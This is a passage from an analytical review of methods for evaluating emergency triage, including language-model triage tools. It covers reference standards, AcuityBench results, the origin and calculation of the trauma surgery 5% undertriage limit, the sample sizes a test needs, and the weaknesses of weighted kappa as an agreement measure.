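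Missing items are a larger problem. The sensitivity of the two highest Manchester levels for adult R1 patients was 47% at Erasmus MC, a university hospital in Rotterdam, 72% at the nearby Maasstad Hospital and 87% at Hospital Fernando Fonseca in Portugal. The Portuguese hospital had no data on high-care admission or emergency surgery, so some patients who belonged in R1 were placed in a lower category, which may have inflated the measured sensitivity. When the researchers counted only intensive care and death in the department, which all three hospitals recorded in the same way, sensitivity was 80%, 86% and 84%.

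Both Dutch hospitals recorded the full list, so missing items can't explain the gap between them. The researchers suggest that Erasmus MC's patients are harder to triage because more of them have rare or multiple illnesses.

The Portuguese hospital also had the highest undertriage rate, at 14.1% of all adults, despite its high sensitivity. Sensitivity here covers only R1 patients, but the undertriage rate also includes R2 patients whom nurses placed in the two lowest levels.

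### How triage changes later outcomes

Triage and treatment partly determine the outcomes that researchers use to judge triage. For example, a nurse may send a patient with anaphylaxis straight to a treatment bay, where adrenaline works and the patient goes home. A study that judges severity by hospital admission would classify the patient as not seriously ill and the nurse's decision as overtriage. A department that treats emergencies well will therefore seem to have more false alarms.

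A triage level can also affect the care that is later used to judge whether it was correct. A patient with a high triage level may be more likely to get a drip and a full set of tests, and under the Manchester composite a drip is enough for R2. Sax and colleagues similarly suspect that when nurses overestimate urgency, doctors then use more resources.

These effects matter even more when researchers test a language model on old records, because the outcomes followed from the nurse's decision, not the model's. If the model assigns the patient with anaphylaxis to the slowest queue, a study that judges urgency by admission would count that answer as correct because the patient went home well, even though the wait could have been fatal. A tool can therefore look safe on old records because nurses caught the emergencies it would have missed.

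Recording the time of each treatment solves part of the problem. A patient who needs a ventilator within an hour of arrival was probably already very ill at triage, while one who needs it eight hours later may not have been. *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions* uses timing this way, with definitions that Sax and colleagues developed for their 2023 study.

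### Nurses' levels compared with health records

Sax and colleagues wanted a standard that a computer could apply to every visit. Five emergency physicians and three emergency nurses agreed on lists of treatments that indicate a critical illness. They adjusted the rules while reviewing more than 400 records. To test the rules, they reviewed another 200 records without seeing the computer's results, and their judgments matched those results 96% of the time.

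The most serious group of treatments is lifesaving interventions within an hour of arrival, such as invasive ventilation, a blood transfusion or transfer to intensive care. The next group contains the same interventions after the first hour, along with others such as ventilation through a mask, concentrated glucose and injected psychiatric drugs. Both groups appear in the table as critical interventions.

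| ESI level the nurse gave | Undertriage if the patient had | Overtriage if the patient had |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not possible | Fewer than two kinds of resource and no critical intervention |
| 2 | A lifesaving intervention within an hour | Fewer than two kinds of resource |
| 3 | Any critical intervention | Fewer than two kinds of resource |
| 4 | Two or more kinds of resource, any listed intervention, or admission | No resources |
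| 5 | Any resource, any listed intervention, or admission | Not possible |

The researchers applied these rules to 5.3 million adult visits to 21 Kaiser Permanente emergency departments in Northern California between 2016 and 2020. Nurses undertriaged 3.3% of visits and overtriaged 28.9%. But when a patient needed a critical intervention, nurses chose level 1 or 2 only 65.9% of the time. The overall undertriage rate was low because these patients made up only about 3% of visits.

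Nurses did better with the sickest patients. Among those who needed a lifesaving intervention within an hour, 39.1% received level 1 and 46.8% level 2, which still calls for rapid care. The other 14.1%, about 4,000 people, received level 3, 4 or 5. The published rates imply that nurses assigned those three levels to roughly 56,000 patients who needed some critical intervention, so most of the missed patients needed help less urgently. Nearly 12,000 level-3 patients received concentrated glucose, and some may have developed low blood sugar only while they waited.

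A language model that copied these nurses perfectly would have an undertriage rate of zero when scored against their labels, but it would miss about a third of the patients who needed a critical intervention. If a better model recognised half of those missed patients, an evaluator using the nurses' labels would count each correct recognition as an overtriage error.

Using the nurses' labels as the correct answers would also hide unequal treatment. After adjustment for vital signs, other illnesses and several other factors, Black patients were 18.5% more likely than White patients to be undertriaged. A model that copied the nurses would reproduce this difference, and comparing its output with their labels would not reveal it.

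Poor nursing does not fully explain the missing third. Some patients got worse after triage, and no nurse or model could have identified all of them from what was known on arrival. Severe pain, distress and confusion are valid reasons for level 2, but they are difficult to extract from records. The nurses were using version 4 of the ESI, and the Emergency Nurses Association published a fifth edition of its handbook in 2023 with more detailed guidance on levels 1 and 2. However, undertriage varied threefold between the 21 departments, which suggests at least part of it was avoidable.

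### One tool judged by experts and by outcomes

*Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* (Wong and Wong, 2026) tested a tool called MECR-RAG against both kinds of standard. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program finds relevant documents and adds them to a language model's prompt. MECR-RAG summarises the triage nurse's note, selects up to two sections of Hong Kong's triage guidelines, and searches the records of 3,000 other visits for similar patients. The model then suggests one triage level based on the patient's risk, one based on the guidelines and one based on the similar cases, and reconciles the three.

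The researchers tested MECR-RAG on 236 visits to Princess Margaret Hospital in Hong Kong, with DeepSeek-V3 as its language model. Two senior nurses independently rated each visit from the information available at triage, and a third settled disagreements. MECR-RAG matched the panel's final rating on a five-level scale in 80% of visits, compared with 54% for DeepSeek-V3 without the added documents. The guidelines helped most with the most critical patients, and the similar cases helped most in the middle levels. Measured by weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, agreement between MECR-RAG and the panel was about as high as agreement between the first two nurses.

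Wong and Wong then grouped the levels into immediate (1 and 2), urgent (3) and non-urgent (4 and 5). Measured against the panel, MECR-RAG undertriaged 3 of the 236 patients (1.3%) and overtriaged 30 (12.7%). The plain model undertriaged 4 and overtriaged 68.

For the 226 patients with enough follow-up, the researchers also applied a version of the Manchester composite. It put 13 patients in R1, 117 in R2 and 96 in R3. They compared the two models with the nurses who had originally triaged the patients:

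| | R1 or R2 patients rated non-urgent (of 130) | R3 patients rated urgent or immediate (of 96) |
|---|---|---|
| MECR-RAG | 6 | 19 |
| Plain model | 8 | 30 |
| Original nurses | 13 | 18 |

By this standard, MECR-RAG missed 4.6% of the patients with a more serious course, while the nurses missed 10%. The difference matters because non-urgent patients at this hospital typically wait about four hours, while urgent patients wait about half an hour.

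The patients MECR-RAG got wrong according to the panel appear to be entirely different from those it got wrong according to outcomes. It rated three patients urgent whom the panel considered immediate. The six emergencies it missed according to outcomes were all in the non-urgent group. The panel agreed with every non-urgent rating, so those six count as correct when the tool is scored against the panel's labels.

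It is unclear how many of the six were real errors. All were in R2, which includes anyone the hospital admitted, and a patient can be admitted with a broken bone that could safely have waited four hours. None of the three methods rated an R1 patient non-urgent, but there were only 13 R1 patients. A tool that misses one in five such patients would still have roughly a 5% chance of missing none of the 13.

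The researchers also combined the errors into a harm score, which counts an R2 patient rated non-urgent as twice as bad as an R3 patient rated too high. This gives MECR-RAG 31 points, the nurses 44 and the plain model 46. MECR-RAG also has the best score at any higher ratio, but the plain model does better than the nurses if a missed R2 patient is more than 2.4 times as bad as a false alarm.

### What to do when clinicians disagree

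Clinicians disagree most about patients in the middle of the scale. In a Swedish study that Farrohknia and colleagues reviewed, 423 nurses rated 18 written cases on the five-level Canadian scale. Agreement was 85% at level 1 and 65% at level 5, but 32% to 40% at levels 2 through 4.

Suppose three doctors would tell a patient to see a doctor within 48 hours (C on the home scale) and two would send the patient to the emergency department now (D). If the evaluator forces a consensus, C is right and D is overtriage. If the evaluator accepts two adjacent levels, both answers are right. The evaluator could also ask the tool several times and compare the spread of its answers with the doctors' ratings. The ideal tool would then answer C 60% of the time and D 40%.

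Forcing a consensus produces simple error rates but discards the fact that two of the five doctors suspected an emergency. Accepting either of two levels, as Ramaswamy and colleagues did in their test of ChatGPT Health, is fairer to the tool. It also makes the test easier, since random guessing among four levels is then right half the time instead of a quarter. When the two levels are C and D, accepting both also leaves open whether the patient should go to hospital, which is often the most important question.

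Matching the spread of doctors' answers preserves the most information and is useful for checking whether a tool recognises uncertainty, but it is not a sensible rule for giving advice. If 40% of doctors chose D, the tool would send identical patients to hospital at random 40% of the time. At a cost ratio of 19:1, the threshold for referral is a 5% chance of an emergency, so a tool should recommend hospital every time the chance is 40%. However, the share of doctors who choose D is not the probability of an emergency, because it also reflects the cost ratio each doctor applies.

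### AcuityBench

Linzmayer and colleagues used all three approaches in AcuityBench, released in May 2026. It contains 914 cases from five public collections, including 362 posts from a medical forum on Reddit and the 78 cases from the ChatGPT Health study. For 247 cases, the researchers could convert the original labels to the four-level home scale. Twenty emergency physicians rated the other 667, with five per case, and could choose one level or two adjacent ones.

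The researchers measured disagreement by squaring the number of levels between each pair of ratings and averaging the results. They classed a case as ambiguous if the average was above 0.75. This produced three groups:

- 527 clear cases with one correct level
- 170 cases with two acceptable adjacent levels
- 217 ambiguous cases with no single correct answer

A case can count as "clear" even when the doctors disagreed. Three ratings of C and two of D average 0.6, which counts as a clear C, but four ratings of C and one of A average 1.6, which makes the case ambiguous. A tool may therefore be marked wrong for sending a patient to hospital when two out of five emergency physicians would have done the same.

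The researchers tested 12 models in two ways. In the multiple-choice version, the model had to pick a triage level. In the conversation version, it answered freely, and GPT-4.1 judged which level the answer conveyed. They asked each model five times per case and used its most common answer. The table shows errors as a share of all 527 clear cases.

| Model | Overtriage, multiple choice | Undertriage, multiple choice | Overtriage, conversation | Undertriage, conversation |
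|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.7% | 7.1% | 2.5% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.2% | 2.5% | 6.8% | 16.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.5% | 16.5% | 3.6% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.2% | 8.5% | 4.9% | 17.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.4% | 14.8% | 2.7% | 26.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | 5.7% | 5.7% | 19.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 16.5% | 10.6% | 7.8% | 15.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.1% | 4.2% | 8.0% | 14.0% |
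| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28.8% | 8.2% | 4.7% | 25.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 13.9% | 27.7% | 4.7% | 30.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 26.8% | 17.1% | 2.3% | 30.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31.3% | 15.4% | 2.5% | 35.7% |

Half of the clear cases are emergencies, which no model can overtriage. On multiple-choice questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash overtriaged 25.1% of the clear cases, or about 50% of those where overtriage was possible.

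Claude Opus 4.7 was the most accurate model in the multiple-choice version, at 85.3%, compared with 79.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Gemini identified 260 of the 262 emergencies, and it is the better choice if undertriage is more than about 2.3 times as bad as overtriage. Newer models have since replaced both.

All 12 models overtriaged less and undertriaged more in conversation than when asked for a letter. GPT-5.4's accuracy was 77.2% in both versions, but its undertriage rate more than doubled in conversation. In emergencies, responses often began with a suggestion to call the doctor or visit urgent care, and gave the reasons for going to the emergency department only later. A test that asks for a letter can therefore make a chatbot look safer than it is in use.

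The conversation results depend on the triage level GPT-4.1 assigned to each answer. Two researchers checked 132 answers and agreed with the model 75% and 84% of the time, and with each other 73% of the time. They found no sign that the model consistently chose levels that were too low. They did not test how patients would interpret the same answers.

On the 170 cases with two acceptable levels, the models chose one of them between 74% and 91% of the time in the multiple-choice version. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored similarly, at 87% and 85%, but GPT-5-mini chose the more urgent level in 37% of its acceptable answers and Gemini in 75%.

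In 70 of the ambiguous cases, about one in ten of all the cases the physicians rated, one doctor would have kept the patient at home and another would have sent them to the emergency department immediately. No model came close to matching the doctors' spread of opinion. On average, a model's answers would have had to move by 0.8 to 1.0 triage levels to match it. Some of this distance is due to chance, because five answers from a model and five from doctors are small samples.

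The models were also much more consistent than the doctors. More than half of the pooled answers from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell on a single level in 91% of the ambiguous cases, compared with only 8% for the doctors' ratings. The pooled answers were 0.32 levels more urgent than the doctors' on average. The models' answers therefore match medical opinion poorly, but a tool should lean towards urgency in doubtful cases if missed emergencies are worse than false alarms.

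The researchers then showed GPT-5.4 the doctors' ratings and asked it to explain the disagreement and choose a level. An independent emergency physician reviewed 20 of the most divided cases and rated every explanation at least 4 out of 5, but agreed with the model's chosen level in only 10 cases and with the panel's median in 6. In one case, a person had walked through a doorway near a bat. The physician agreed with the model's explanation that the answer depended on whether the bat could have touched her, but would have kept her at home, while the model chose to send her to hospital.

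This suggests that much of the disagreement is about how much risk to accept, which a larger panel would not resolve. Using a language model to settle it is also risky. The researchers took 20 cases that all the doctors had rated as emergencies and showed GPT-5.4 false ratings in which the doctors disagreed. It chose the emergency department for 14 cases, but advised an appointment within 48 hours for five and staying at home for one.

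## How much undertriage is tolerable, and of what total

After deciding which patients had an emergency, evaluators must decide how many of them a tool may miss. The best-known limit comes from American trauma surgery, which aims for undertriage below 5% and accepts overtriage of roughly 25% to 35%. The developers of at least one patient-facing tool drew partly on trauma guidance when they set their limit at 5%. That figure is less reliable than it looks, because surgeons settled on it by agreement and because two common ways of calculating undertriage can give results that differ more than tenfold for the same patients.

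### Where the 5% came from

The American College of Surgeons sets standards for US trauma centres, the hospitals equipped to treat severe injuries. Davis, Dirks and colleagues (2017), in *Attempting to validate the overtriage/undertriage matrix at a Level I trauma center*, trace the limit on undertriage through the college's handbook. According to the 2006 edition, "it was generally agreed" that overtriage of 25% to 50% was acceptable if it kept undertriage below 5%. Undertriage then meant taking a patient with major trauma to a hospital that was not a trauma centre.

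The 2014 edition narrowed the overtriage range to 25% to 35% and left the 5% undertriage figure unchanged. It also extended triage rates to a trauma centre's decision about whether to call out its full trauma team for a patient. Davis and colleagues found no study that validated the recommended ranges.

The current wording is looser. The July 2025 revision of the American College of Surgeons' *Resources for Optimal Care of the Injured Patient* (2022) includes a standard requiring trauma centres to review their "over and under triage rates", but that standard gives no percentage. A separate standard lists eight criteria for calling the full team, such as a blood pressure below 90 in an adult or a gunshot wound to the neck, chest or abdomen. According to Trauma News, a trade publication, the 2022 edition left out some helpful information from its predecessor. A new edition, released in October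 2026, takes effect in October 2027. Researchers have kept citing the old targets, as Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025) do in *Determining the Optimal Cutoff Value for the Reverse Shock Index*.

"Major trauma" in the benchmark means an Injury Severity Score above 15. A trained coder grades each injury, squares the worst grade in each of the three most severely injured parts of the body, and adds the squares. A single injury of grade 4 scores 16 and counts as major trauma, while injuries of grades 3, 2 and 1 in different parts of the body score 14 and don't. Davis and colleagues cite research in which a score of 16 corresponded to a 10% risk of dying. Nobody can calculate the score at triage, because it depends on diagnoses that doctors make later.

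### The same 50 patients, 4.8% or 53.8%

The 2014 handbook introduced a table for calculating the rates, the Cribari matrix. Its undertriage rate is the number of major trauma patients who did not get a full trauma team, divided by the number of all patients who did not get one. The researchers Peng and Xiang objected that the divisor should be all patients with major trauma.

The TRAUMALERT study shows how much this matters. Linder, Holmberg and colleagues (2019), in *A prospective stepped wedge cohort evaluation of the new national trauma team activation criteria*, followed trauma patients at five hospitals before and after a change in the rules for calling the team. These are the patients under the old rules:

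| | Major trauma | No major trauma | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full team | 43 | 107 | 150 |
| Limited team or none | 50 | 987 | 1,037 |
| Total | 93 | 1,094 | 1,187 |

The Cribari matrix divides the 50 missed patients by 1,037, which gives an undertriage rate of 4.8% (100% minus the negative predictive value) and meets the benchmark. Peng and Xiang's formula divides the same 50 by 93, which gives 53.8% (100% minus the sensitivity).

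The overtriage rate changes in the opposite direction. The 107 unnecessary call-outs are 71.3% of all full-team call-outs, but they involve only 9.8% of the patients without major trauma. The old rules therefore look safe but too quick to call the full team under the pair of rates that includes the 71.3%, and dangerous but sparing with the full team under the pair that includes the 9.8%.

The new rules cut limited-team call-outs from 988 to 531, and nearly all of the reduction was in patients without major trauma. The hospitals missed 39 of 79 major trauma patients, or 49.4%, a slightly lower share than before. But the Cribari rate rose to 7.1% (39 of 551), above the 5% limit, because the denominator no longer included hundreds of lightly injured people. Neither rate changed by a statistically significant amount. On these numbers, the hospitals could have brought the Cribari rate back under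 5% by calling a limited team for 230 more lightly injured people, without finding any more major trauma patients.

Linder and colleagues regard undertriage as a share of all major trauma as the more robust measure when the rules change. They say its main weakness is that nobody has defined an acceptable level for it. A critic who applies the 5% limit to this share is using a figure that the 2014 handbook paired with a different calculation.

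The gap also appears outside Sweden. In *Injury Severity Score Precision for Determining Undertriage in Trauma Consultation Patients* (2024), Dunham, Huang and colleagues applied both formulas to one hospital in Ohio. Undertriage was 21.7% with the Cribari matrix and 64.2% with Peng and Xiang's divisor. They also collected seven earlier studies whose data allowed the second calculation, which gave rates from 15.3% to 84.6%.

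Another method counts only departures from the hospital's own rules. The Washington State Department of Health's *Undertriage Calculation Methods* (2021) describes taking the number of patients who met the criteria for a trauma team but didn't get one, and dividing it by the number who met the criteria. Davis and colleagues' hospital in Fresno, California, followed its rules for 99% of patients, so its undertriage rate is about 1% by this method. Its rate is 24% by the Cribari matrix and 55% as a share of all major trauma.

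The choice of divisor matters most when emergencies are rare. Choi and colleagues studied 333,995 injured children in South Korea, of whom 240 died in hospital. A rule that flagged no children would have missed all 240 deaths and still had a Cribari undertriage rate of 0.07%. The researchers used Peng and Xiang's divisor because deaths were rare. Their preferred cut-offs, which combine blood pressure, heart rate and level of consciousness, missed 9.17% of the deaths and wrongly flagged 30.94% of the survivors.

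### Changing who counts as badly injured

The undertriage rate also depends on how major trauma is defined. In *Calculating trauma triage precision* (2012), Lossius, Rehn and colleagues applied eight definitions to the same 1,384 patients at a Norwegian hospital. For the four definitions below, undertriage is a share of all major trauma cases, and overtriage is a share of all team call-outs.

| Definition of major trauma | Patients who meet it | Undertriage | Overtriage |
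|---|---|---|---|
| Injury Severity Score above 15 | 470 | 23.4% | 66.9% |
| New Injury Severity Score above 15 | 585 | 28.4% | 61.5% |
| Death within 30 days, or a penetrating wound to the head, neck, trunk or upper part of a limb | 132 | 12.9% | 89.4% |
| The same, or more than two days in intensive care, or an early transfer on a breathing tube | 313 | 15.3% | 75.7% |

The New Injury Severity Score uses the three worst injuries wherever they are in the body, so two severe head injuries both count. The difference between the two scores' undertriage rates may be due to chance. The definitions based on deaths and wounds gave clearly lower undertriage than the New Injury Severity Score, perhaps because a stab wound to the chest is hard to overlook.

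Dunham and colleagues narrowed the definition of undertriage in steps. Of 1,031 patients for whom the Ohio hospital called no trauma team at all, 218 (21.1%) had major trauma, 101 (9.8%) had major trauma and either died or had a long stay in hospital or intensive care, and 15 (1.5%) had major trauma and either died or left for a hospice. Most of the 101 were elderly or had other illnesses, so it is uncertain how much a trauma team would have helped them.

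### Whether missed patients come to harm

In the raw figures, missed patients do better than patients whom the full team treated. If the benchmark measures danger, they should do worse than similar patients who had the full team. In Ohio, 5.5% of major trauma patients without a full team died in hospital, compared with 24.8% of those with one. In *Trauma triage criteria as predictors of severe injury*, Holmberg, Mani and colleagues (2022) found the same pattern in Sweden, where one of 47 missed patients died within 30 days, compared with 19 of the 116 whom the criteria had picked out.

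These comparisons can't show that a miss is harmless, because hospitals call the team for the patients who look closest to death. An earlier study that Davis and colleagues describe found no raw difference in deaths, but the missed patients had about twice the odds of dying after adjustment for injury severity. Tignanelli (2018) also linked not following the college's minimum criteria with deaths among undertriaged patients.

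Reviewing individual delays is more informative. In Fresno, 58 of the 1,256 missed patients needed abdominal surgery, and reviewers judged that three had waited too long without good reason. One of the three had low blood pressure and reached surgery a minute past the hospital's one-hour limit. The evidence of harm is stronger for the older question of which hospital a patient reaches. In one study, patients who didn't initially go to a trauma centre had 3.8 times the odds of dying.

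None of this justifies choosing 5% over 3% or 10%. Reaching 5% could also be very expensive. Davis and colleagues cite an estimate that trauma centres in Pennsylvania would need five times their capacity to comply, although in a national simulation, taking every undertriaged patient required 51% more capacity.

### Carrying the limit over to a language model

Trauma surgeons accept undertriage of up to 5%. Treating the same rate as acceptable for a language model requires four assumptions, all of them doubtful: a missed emergency does about as much harm in a chat as in a trauma centre, emergencies are about as common among the people assessed, both percentages have the same denominator, and someone is about as likely to correct the mistake.

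A miss by a patient-facing tool probably does more harm than one in Fresno, where a "missed" patient was already inside a trauma centre and even the lowest level of response brought the emergency medicine team and a surgical resident within 30 minutes. If a chatbot tells someone having a stroke to sleep it off, that person gets none of this care. But some emergencies in a general chatbot test may be able to wait a few hours without much damage, so the average harm depends on the mix of cases.

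Prevalence differs even more. In Fresno, 32% of the patients had major trauma, compared with 8% in the TRAUMALERT table, and emergencies may be rarer still among people who type a health question into a chatbot. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 users have an emergency. A tool that tells everyone to stay at home misses all 200, but its Cribari undertriage rate is 2%, which is low enough to pass.

The overtriage limit has the opposite problem: a cautious tool could hardly meet it. If the tool catches 190 of the 200 emergencies, limiting needless referrals to 35% of all referrals allows only about 102 of them, or about 1% of the 9,800 people without an emergency.

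A developer who quotes the 5% therefore has to say what it is a percentage of. Tools A and B from the earlier net benefit example miss 10 and 40 of the 200 emergencies. Their undertriage rates are 5% and 20% of all emergencies, but 0.15% and 0.43% of the users they don't send to hospital. For a patient-facing tool, the share of all emergencies missed is the better measure of safety, because adding healthy users can't lower it.

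The trauma figures already reflect some later corrections. Davis and colleagues classified patients by the highest level of response they received, so if staff noticed a mistake and called the full team, the case was not recorded as a miss. A nurse can likewise correct a clinician-facing tool by overruling it. At home, the patient or a relative has to notice that the patient is getting worse, and a confident answer from the tool may delay that. A tool can reduce this risk by naming the symptoms that should send the patient to hospital, but this advice does not affect its score on a test that records only the first triage level.

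Misses by a patient-facing tool do more harm and there are fewer chances to correct them, which are reasons to set its limit below 5% of all emergencies. The large number of people without an emergency is a reason to set it higher, since tool A is better than tool B only if a miss is at least as bad as about 82 needless referrals. The limit has to be justified by how bad misses are compared with needless referrals, not by surgeons' agreement about a different decision.

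### Other ways to set a limit

One alternative is to require the tool to do no worse than the people who do triage now, which avoids setting a standard that no one meets. The nurses whom Sax and colleagues studied undertriaged 3.3% of all visits but 34.1% of the patients who needed a critical intervention, so they would have far exceeded a 5% limit on the second rate. The comparison is fair only if both work from the same information, so a telephone triage nurse is a closer match for a chatbot than a nurse who can see the patient. The comparison also matters little for users who would otherwise have asked no one.

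Another option is to set a separate limit for each condition, because an hour's delay matters more in a stroke than in a broken wrist. Emergency medicine already does this for chest pain, where, as mentioned earlier, many clinicians set the limit at 0.1% and the American College of Emergency Physicians sets it at 1% to 2%.

Those limits are shares of the patients sent home, so they have the same kind of divisor as the Cribari matrix. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people with chest pain will have a serious event, and doctors send 600 of the 1,000 home. A 1% limit allows six misses, or 6% of the serious events, and a 2% limit allows twelve, or 12%. In this example, the college's recommendation is no stricter than the surgeons' 5% would be if it were a share of all emergencies, while the clinicians' 0.1% is far stricter.

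A hospital could also tolerate no misses at all, but this is workable only for a list of warning signs, not for a list of diseases such as stroke or anaphylaxis, because a tool receives symptoms and the diagnosis comes later. For example, a fixed rule can send every user with a newly drooping face to hospital, including some with Bell's palsy who don't need to go. That rule won't catch a stroke that begins as dizziness.

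The eight criteria in the current trauma standards are a list of this kind. *Simple modification of trauma mechanism alarm criteria published for the TraumaNetwork DGU®* reports that a Swiss trauma centre using such a list called no team for 80 of 406 major trauma patients (19.7%), although 72 of the 80 met at least one criterion. If staff had followed the list every time, they would have missed eight patients (2.0%). However, 76.3% of the team's actual call-outs were for patients without major trauma.

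For a patient-facing tool, the most defensible standard is probably a list of warning signs for which the tool must always send the patient to hospital, plus a limit on undertriage for each other condition. The performance of nurses or telephone services is more useful as a minimum, because comparing the tool with them shows whether introducing it would make care worse.

### How many cases it takes

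A tool may meet a hospital's chosen limit in a small test by luck. Suppose a tool misses 5% of emergencies. The chance that it gets n in a row right is 0.95 to the power n, which first falls below 5% at n = 59. A tester who sees no misses in 59 emergencies can therefore put the upper limit on the miss rate just below 5%, with one-sided confidence of 95%. For a limit of 1%, the same calculation requires 299 emergencies with no misses.

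Each miss raises the number required:

| Misses in the test | Emergencies needed to show a rate below 5% | Emergencies needed to show a rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |
| 3 | 153 | 773 |
| 5 | 208 | 1,049 |

The tester has to fix the number of cases in advance, because adding cases after each miss until the tool passes gives it extra chances to pass by luck.

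In AcuityBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro missed two of 262 emergencies when it had to pick a triage level. The upper confidence limit on its miss rate for similar cases is about 2.4%, which is below 5% but not below 1%.

The smallest test also often fails good tools. A tool with a true miss rate of 2% has only a 30% chance of catching all 59 emergencies. With 208 emergencies and up to five misses allowed, its chance of passing rises to about 76% at the same standard of proof.

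Setting a separate limit for each condition requires more test cases. Twenty conditions with 59 cases each take 1,180 cases. If no misses are allowed, a tool that misses 5% of every condition would still pass about one of the 20 by luck, on average, while a tool that misses only 1% would have about one chance in 140,000 of passing them all. Testers who want separate limits therefore need more cases per condition and some allowance for misses, though no number of cases can prove that a tool never misses a stroke.

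Comparisons need larger samples too. If nurses and a tool both miss 10% of emergencies, a study needs about 450 emergencies for each to have an 80% chance of showing that the tool misses at most five percentage points more. Fewer may be enough if both assess the same patients. Detecting a change after an update takes similarly large samples. Linder and colleagues calculated that they needed 553 patients in each period to detect a rise in the Cribari rate from 4% to 8%.

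All these figures assume that the test emergencies are independent and resemble those the tool's users will have, so 59 versions of one stroke case don't count as 59 emergencies. If 2% of users have an emergency, a developer has to follow up about 2,950 users to find 59 real emergencies, and about 14,950 to find 299.

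## Agreement scores and results on recorded emergency visits

Hospital records can supply the hundreds of emergencies that a safety test needs. Researchers run a language model on thousands of past visits and compare its answers with the urgency levels that staff assigned at the time. They usually summarise the results as an accuracy figure or an agreement score, and both can be high even when the tool often underestimates urgency.

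### Exact accuracy and looser versions

Exact accuracy is the share of patients who get the same level from the tool as from the reference standard. Clinicians often differ by one level, so many evaluators also accept answers that are one level off in either direction. Under this measure, called accuracy within one level, a level-2 patient whom the tool rates 3 counts as correct. Heerschap and colleagues accept only exact matches and answers one level too urgent, and call the result "acceptable accuracy".

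Severe undertriage includes only answers at least two levels less urgent than the reference standard, so it excludes the potentially dangerous error of rating an ESI level 2 patient as level 3.

*Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* defines "safety" as the share of answers at the correct urgency level or higher. This equals 100% minus the undertriage rate, so a tool that sends everyone to hospital scores 100%.

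### Weighted kappa

If most patients are level 3, a tool can agree with a nurse much of the time just by always answering 3. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. The psychologist Jacob Cohen later added weights, so that large disagreements lower the score more than small ones. A common version squares the distance between the two levels:

κ_w = 1 − D_observed / D_chance

D_observed is the average of (i − j)² over all patients, where i is the reference level and j is the tool's level. D_chance is the same average we would expect if the tool's answers were shuffled at random among the patients. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

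MedCalc's *Inter-Rater Agreement (Kappa)* expresses the same weights in terms of partial credit, which is 1 − (i − j)²/(k − 1)² on a scale with k levels. On the five-level ESI, an answer one level off gets 94% of the credit for a correct one.

*A multi-national observational study on the concordance between the translational triage tool* gives the usual argument for squaring the distance between triage categories in weighted kappa, which is that moving a patient from red to yellow is less serious than moving them from red to green. But the squared distance is the same in both directions, so weighted kappa treats undertriage and overtriage alike.

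Suppose 300 patients are spread evenly over three levels. A lenient tool underestimates some of them, and a cautious tool overestimates just as many:

| Reference level | Patients | Lenient tool | Cautious tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 80 correct, 20 rated 2 | 100 correct |
| 2 | 100 | 80 correct, 20 rated 3 | 80 correct, 20 rated 1 |
| 3 | 100 | 100 correct | 80 correct, 20 rated 2 |

Each tool makes 40 one-level errors, so D_observed is 40/300, or 0.133. D_chance is 1.333 for both tools, so both score 0.90. But the lenient tool undertriages 20% of the patients at each of the two most urgent levels, while the cautious tool undertriages nobody.

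With a more realistic mix of patients, the lenient tool can score higher on weighted kappa. Suppose 10 of the 300 patients are level 1, 40 are level 2 and 250 are level 3, and each tool makes the same kinds of errors at the same rates as before. The lenient tool now makes 10 errors and scores 0.92. The cautious tool makes 58, nearly all of them on level-3 patients, and scores 0.69.

Many missed emergencies can occur alongside high agreement scores in real data too. In *Evaluating implementation of the Emergency Severity Index in a Belgian hospital*, nurses' ratings of written cases had a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.92 against the handbook's answers. Yet 37.8% of their ratings for level-2 cases were wrong, and 99.2% of those errors were undertriage. In *Comment on Alquraini et al*, Mirhaghi (2015) objects to a Saudi study that reported a kappa of 0.871 although nurses had agreed on only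 52% to 61% of patients at each level. He argues that weighted kappa greatly understates one-level disagreements, and that very sick patients are too rare to affect it much.

The labels researchers give kappa values do not help much either. Twomey (2011), in *Performance characteristics of the South African Triage Scale (Adult version)*, compares three sets of labels and calls all cut-offs between such labels arbitrary. A kappa of 0.47 is "moderate" in one set, "fair to good" in another and "fair" in the third.

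### Weighting errors by their severity

Van der Wulp and van Stel (2009), in *Adjusting weigthed kappa for severity of mistriage decreases reported reliability*, thought the standard weights gave triage errors too much credit. Their triage-weighted kappa bases the credit for an error on how serious it is, and it gives lower scores than the standard linear and quadratic versions. For the Belgian nurses, the triage-weighted kappa was 0.79, compared with 0.84 for the linear version, 0.92 for the quadratic version and 0.72 for the unweighted kappa.

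The usefulness of a severity-based scheme depends on its weights. *Validity and Reliability of the Emergency Severity Index in a Spanish Hospital* (Cairós-Ventura, Novo-Muñoz and colleagues, 2019) lists all of its weights. Confusing levels 1 and 2 gets no credit, confusing levels 2 and 3 gets 0.85, levels 3 and 4 get 0.95, and levels 4 and 5 get 0.99. Errors of more than one level get no credit. At that hospital, however, patients at levels 1 and 2 should both be treated immediately, while a level-3 patient may wait an hour. The scheme therefore gives most of the credit for an error that changes the permitted wait by an hour, and none for an error that leaves it unchanged.

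The Spanish weights are also the same for undertriage and overtriage. In the example with 100 patients at each level, they give the lenient tool 0.83 and the cautious tool 0.85. This small gap comes from the correction for chance, not from an extra penalty for undertriage. On the hospital's own patients, a nurse matched the physicians' level only 55% of the time, but the adapted kappa was still 0.88.

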